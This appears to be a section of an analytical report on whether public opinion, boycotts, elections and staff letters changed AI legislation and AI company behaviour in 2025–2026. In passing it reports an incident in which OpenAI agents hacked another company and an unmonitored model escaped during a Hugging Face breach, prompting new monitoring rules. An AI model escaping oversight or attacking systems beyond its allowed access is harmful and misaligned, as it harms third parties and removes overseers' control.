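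### Laws in California and Washington

American states have passed more law on the most powerful AI systems than Britain has. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, undergo outside audits and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, after several big AI companies opposed it. In his veto message he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

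After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, for advice. A year later he signed SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It has no audit or shutdown requirement. Legislators had voted for both bills, so more public support in their districts would have changed little. Wiener needed Newsom's approval, and he got it with a bill that required less of developers. This all happened before the incidents of 2026 and most of the advertising.

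The clearest vote in Congress so far came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from President Trump's tax and spending bill. Voters disliked the ban, but senators had also heard from 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors who wanted to keep their powers, and from groups campaigning for children's safety. Because officials of both parties agreed with the public, it is impossible to say whether senators were responding to voters or to those officials.

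Republicans soon tried again to limit state AI laws, and Demand Progress, a group that opposed the effort, commissioned a poll of 2,257 likely voters in December 2025. Among Democrats, 61% said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who voted to block state AI laws, while 15% said they would be more likely to. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, still declined to take a position that week, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. He may have known that people who say an issue would affect their vote usually consider many other issues too.

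Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a federal ban on superintelligence and a halt to AI development until the country has safety rules (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026)). Trump rejected guardrails altogether in September 2026, even though the incidents involved American companies and most American voters thought he was not taking AI risks seriously enough. British ministers reacted to the same events in almost the opposite way. Evidently, a focusing event doesn't determine what a government does when its leader has already committed to winning an AI race.

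### Elections and industry money

The midterm elections of November 3, 2026, gave voters a chance to punish members of Congress over AI, but the results are poor evidence of what voters think about AI. In October, only about a fifth of Americans put it among their top five issues. A candidate who supports AI regulation may have lost because voters were unhappy about prices, or won because they were a Democrat in a Democratic district.

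Political committees make the results even harder to interpret. Leading the Future, the committee that opposes most AI regulation, follows the example of Fairshake, which cryptocurrency companies funded. In 2024 Fairshake's network spent about $40 million on advertisements for the Republican who defeated Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. The advertisements didn't mention cryptocurrency, so voters learned nothing about the issue from them, and the votes didn't show what people thought about it. Other members of Congress could still conclude that opposing the industry could put their seats at risk.

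A committee's win rate is also misleading, whichever side it is on. Suppose it backs 20 candidates, 17 of whom were already heading for easy victories, and 18 win. It can advertise a 90% success rate after changing at most one result. A better test would compare how far candidates ran ahead of or behind their party's usual share of the vote, with and without the spending. Researchers could then check whether winners who had faced a million dollars of hostile advertising voted differently on AI the next year from similar members who hadn't.

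### How to tell education from the incidents

ControlAI had more than 110 British supporters by January 2026 and 125 by May, and Sobel tabled NC12 in March. The summer's incidents came too late to explain any of this, SB 53 or the Senate's 99 to 1 vote. After July, the news, the advertisements and the briefings all reached lawmakers together, so timing can't separate their effects.

An experiment could separate them even then. Suppose campaigners had picked half of Britain's 650 constituencies at random in June 2026 and advertised only in those. The incidents would have reached both halves equally. If support for a bill had risen from 10% to 30% among MPs in the advertised half and from 10% to 24% in the other, then:

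effect of advertising = (30 − 10) − (24 − 10) = 6 percentage points

The other 14 points would be due to the incidents, the new Prime Minister and anything else that affected both halves. But with 325 MPs in each half, chance could easily produce a gap of six points. The study could reliably detect only a gap of about ten points or more, and ten is close to what phone calls achieved in Michigan on a much easier issue. MPs also talk to each other, so some of the effect would spread to the other half and shrink the gap further.

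Surveying voters avoids the problem of having so few MPs to study. Researchers could interview several thousand people across both sets of constituencies and ask how important they think AI is and whether they have contacted their MP. If people in the constituencies with advertising cared more about AI and contacted their MPs more often, the experiments in New Mexico and Michigan would give some reason to expect an effect on MPs' votes, but only a rough idea of its size.

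Education may work much better after an incident than before it, so there may be no fixed share of the credit to give each. ControlAI had the amendment ready in March and a full bill by September, and MPs had a reason to read the bill that they didn't have for the amendment. To measure this effect, campaigners would need to advertise in some randomly chosen areas before an incident, in others just after it, and in others not at all. They can assign areas to these three groups now and start advertising in the first, even though they don't control when an incident happens.

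## Does public opinion change what AI companies do?

Public anger led some users to leave ChatGPT over a single weekend in 2026, but AI companies seem to have made their biggest safety decisions that year for other reasons. OpenAI paused part of its training after its agents hacked another company. Anthropic said it dropped a promise to pause because competitors were racing ahead.

People who dislike what an AI company is doing can put pressure on it in several ways:

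| Who applies the pressure | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Cancel, or switch to a rival | Few of them pay, and the rival may be no safer |
| Staff and recruits | Protest, resign or turn down a job | Many will become rich if the company does well |
| Investors | Sell, or refuse to put in more money | They invested because they expected growth |
| Business clients | Take large contracts elsewhere | Some want fewer safeguards |
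| People living near data centres | Block or delay construction | The company can build somewhere else |
| Lawmakers | Impose rules on every company at once | They are slow, and the industry lobbies them |

Customers have limited power over AI companies, even though ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of American card payments in which 2.9% of consumers paid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI in April 2026. Paying customers often cancel or switch for reasons other than safety, so companies could easily fail to notice a few thousand who leave over it.

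Customers don't always want more caution, and they sometimes object to restrictions. In June 2026, Anthropic changed course after a backlash over requests that its Fable 5 model had silently downgraded, according to Fortune (2026). The company said it would still downgrade some requests, partly for national security reasons.

In July, Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that the push for a moratorium on data centres was going mainstream among Democrats in Congress. A company can meet residents' objections about water and electricity without making its models safer. But a long enough delay in building data centres would slow AI development, whatever the residents' reasons for opposing them.

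### When boycotts and protests work

Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, describes research on 210 boycotts, in which the company gave in about 22% of the time. CorpComms Magazine (2021) reports a similar figure from Brayden King, a professor at the school, who says activists get some concession in one in four boycotts that the national media notice. The rate for all boycotts is presumably lower, since most never make the news. Some of the companies may have planned to change anyway.

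Lost sales don't seem to be the main reason companies give in to boycotts. King has found that consumers rarely change what they buy, even when they publicly support a boycott. The publicity does more damage, because it can harm the company's relationships with customers and employees. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) used newspaper reports from 1990 to 2005 to examine why some boycotted companies concede and others don't. According to a summary on civilresistance.info (*Brayden King*), boycotts were more likely to succeed if they attracted a lot of media attention, especially if the company's reputation and sales had already suffered.

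King and Sarah Soule also studied 28 years of protests against companies. On average, the share price fell by 0.4% to 1.0%, mostly on the day of the protest and the day after, BYU News reports. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $4 billion to $10 billion. To the researchers' surprise, big protests did no more damage than small ones, and boycotts did no more than other kinds of protest. The damage depended on press coverage. In a study of boycotts alone, King found that the share price fell by nearly 1% for each day of coverage in the national press, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). Some of that fall may reflect the underlying scandal, since newspapers cover worse scandals for longer.

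Activists also seem to have had slower effects. Between 1993 and 2009, the share of companies with a committee on social responsibility rose from about 13% to 28%, and the share publishing a report on it rose from almost nothing to about 26%. But a committee may not change what a company sells, and AI companies could likewise respond to critics by creating a safety board without changing their products.

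King himself has doubts about whether boycotts still work. He told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that, with so many boycotts now, a company might do better to "wait it out" until news coverage turns to something else.

### The ChatGPT boycott

QuitGPT, the best-measured boycott of an AI company so far, had little to do with AI safety when it began. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation* traces it to a few dozen left-leaning teenagers and people in their twenties in late January 2026. They objected to the $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given to a committee supporting President Trump, and to the immigration service's use of a ChatGPT-based tool to screen résumés. By February 12, more than 17,000 people had signed up. If each cancelled a $20-a-month subscription, OpenAI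 would lose about $4 million a year.

Anthropic wanted legal guarantees that the military would not use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, the administration refused and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Within hours, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, as KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports.

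Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives figures from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use:

| ChatGPT app | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| US uninstalls, Saturday, February 28 | +295% | The day before |
| Average daily uninstalls, February 28 to March 3 | +200% | The previous 30 days |
| Daily US users, Saturday, February 28 | −13% | The day before |
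| Daily US users, Sunday, March 1 | −5% | The day before |
| Daily US users | −2% | The previous week |

News stories led with the 295%, but the 2% is a better measure of what happened to OpenAI. The two daily falls add up to about 17%, so if the number of users was only 2% below the previous week's, most of the drop was probably the usual weekend lull. Uninstalls can triple without much effect on the total if few people uninstall an app on a normal day. (Visits to ChatGPT's website fell by 17%, but Lee appears to compare a Sunday with a Monday.)

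QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million participants in early March, including people who had only promised to stop using ChatGPT or shared a post. Even if all of them had stopped, they would have been about 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

Anthropic gained more in proportion to its size than OpenAI lost. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, reached the top of Apple's US App Store on February 28, and on March 2 it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time in Sensor Tower's data. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Similarweb cautioned that things besides the Pentagon dispute may have contributed to Claude's growth, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*.

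It is hard to attribute a cancellation to a single cause. Alfred Stephen, a software developer in Singapore, was already frustrated with ChatGPT's coding when he learned of Brockman's donation, which he called the last straw. When he cancelled, OpenAI asked what it could have done to keep him, and he answered, "Don't support the fascist regime." The answers OpenAI collects this way are some of the best evidence about the boycott. If OpenAI published how many people gave political or safety reasons before and after February 28, outsiders could separate the protest from ordinary dissatisfaction.

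OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the contract by saying it had "technical safeguards" against abuse. He later called it "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). That is an unusual admission, but it falls well short of cancelling the contract. Employees complained as well as customers. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Records of what OpenAI's managers discussed that week, such as cancellations or threatened resignations, would show whether customers or employees worried them more.

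OpenAI was a promising target by King's criteria, because the boycott had enormous coverage and the company had already missed its own goals for users and revenue. But OpenAI was not publicly traded, so bad publicity could not lower its share price. It was still only considering a stock market listing in June, when Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, found that QuitGPT was still urging people to leave. A listing would make OpenAI more exposed to the kind of damage King measured.

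Uninstalls stayed high, at 413% above the previous year's level in March and 132% above it in April, though an app with more users will have more uninstalls anyway.

### Anthropic drops its pledge

On February 24, 2026, four days before Claude reached the top of the App Store, Anthropic abandoned its best-known safety promise. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be sure the model would be safe. It replaced this promise with a more flexible, nonbinding framework.

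Anthropic explained the change in a blog post, saying that shortcomings in the old policy could hinder its ability to compete, according to CP24 (2026). Semafor reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* points to pressure from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as another possible cause. News broke that same day that he was pressing Anthropic to give the military unrestrained access to Claude. The timing suggests a link, but Hegseth wanted to change how the military could use Claude, while the pledge concerned when Anthropic would stop training. Anthropic also refused his demand a few days later, which makes it less likely that it changed the pledge to satisfy him. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, offers a third explanation,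 that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

Polls at the time showed large majorities for regulating AI, but the pledge was still dropped. That counts against the idea that companies follow public opinion, though less strongly than it first appears, because the pollsters had asked about rules for the whole industry. A person can want a law that binds every company and still accept that one company shouldn't stop alone. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently made a similar suggestion, that no company could slow down by itself without action from regulators. If they meant it, public support for regulation can change what the companies do only if it leads to a law.

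Anthropic also doesn't seem to have lost many customers by dropping the pledge. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on February 27 and by another 51% the next day. The new users were probably responding to Anthropic's dramatic refusal over weapons and surveillance, and many may never have heard of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Educators could tell them about it, since customers who don't know about a promise are unlikely to leave when a company breaks it. To test first whether knowing matters, educators could explain the change to a random half of a large sample of Claude subscribers and compare how many in each half cancel over the next three months.

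### The staff letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. A copy of that day's signatures and comments (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) lists 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By the next day there were more than 1,200 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

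Only a small share of employees signed the letter. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. But several of the most senior people signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

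The July letter put little staff pressure on companies, because employees and managers were jointly asking the government to make a slowdown possible. In the spring, by contrast, the employees who opposed military uses of AI were demanding something their managers didn't want. Amodei's signature is also consistent with Anthropic's February decision, because a company that won't pause alone may still be glad to pause with its competitors.

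Seventy signatories explained in public comments why they signed, and none of them credited a poll, a campaign or anything made for a lay audience. Many described what they had seen at work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training Claude, wrote that the models did more of the work every month. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities at Google, called the recent pace of progress a shock. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, cited the Hugging Face breach.

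The letter was probably more a source of public education than a result of it. Commenters who mentioned the public tended to describe people who lacked information. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that many politicians and other outsiders still thought AI's capabilities "might be marketing". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI argued that democratic decisions are impossible unless the public and policymakers know more about how companies train and use their systems.

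However, the commenters were only 6% of the signatories, and someone writing three sentences about the future of humanity is unlikely to mention earlier influences, such as a blog post from 2015. Earlier outreach may well have led some of them to work in AI safety, though that would be weak evidence about the effect of advertisements aimed at voters.

Protesters also marched from OpenAI's office in San Francisco to Anthropic's headquarters on July 11, shortly before the letter. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, joined them because they had a single, achievable demand: that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing if all the others credibly did the same. This resembles the letter's request for a way to slow down together, but people who worry about a race can easily arrive at the same solution independently, and Anthropic attributed its support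 for the letter to its own research on AI that improves itself, published in June. The letter's organisers could help show whether the march influenced it by publishing the date of their first draft. A survey asking signatories what first made them worry about the pace of AI, and when, would reveal more.

### OpenAI pauses some of its training

Three weeks after the letter, OpenAI announced a limited slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the level the company calls "Critical". The announcement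 doesn't mention public opinion.

The incident is a convincing cause of OpenAI's changes because they addressed the kinds of fault it had exposed. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. Afterwards, OpenAI required monitoring for all such training and for evaluations with tools, on models above a certain capability. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It also restricted connections between its research systems and the internet. If OpenAI had only wanted to calm the public, it could have chosen less demanding measures.

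Another explanation is OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework*, which already required safeguards during the development of any model that reached the Critical level, even one the company didn't plan to release. Under that framework, OpenAI would have needed some of these measures because of the evidence about Astra, even if no agent had escaped. This fits OpenAI's claim, reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), that the changes were not simply a reaction to the breach. But Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, and called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

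Public opinion may have had more influence on how OpenAI presented the pause. OpenAI's headline used "pacing", the word from the staff letter. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that all the leading companies had settled on this milder term, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic said its own guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary. Both companies faced the same worried public, so their different responses probably depended more on what each believed about its own models.

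The threat of regulation is harder to rule out as a motive. A company that has just hacked another one has good reason to look responsible before lawmakers respond, and lawmakers pay attention to voters. The dates of each decision would help show whether public opinion played a part. OpenAI told the public about the breach on July 21 and says it restricted some research "immediately following" the incident. Anything it stopped before July 21 can't have been a response to public anger, although managers may have expected that anger.

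The most useful comparison would be between how a company responds to failures that make the news and how it responds to failures the public never hears about. Independent inspectors with access to the company's internal records could check whether it pauses for as long after both. If it pauses only after public failures, it is responding to pressure, whatever reasons it gives.
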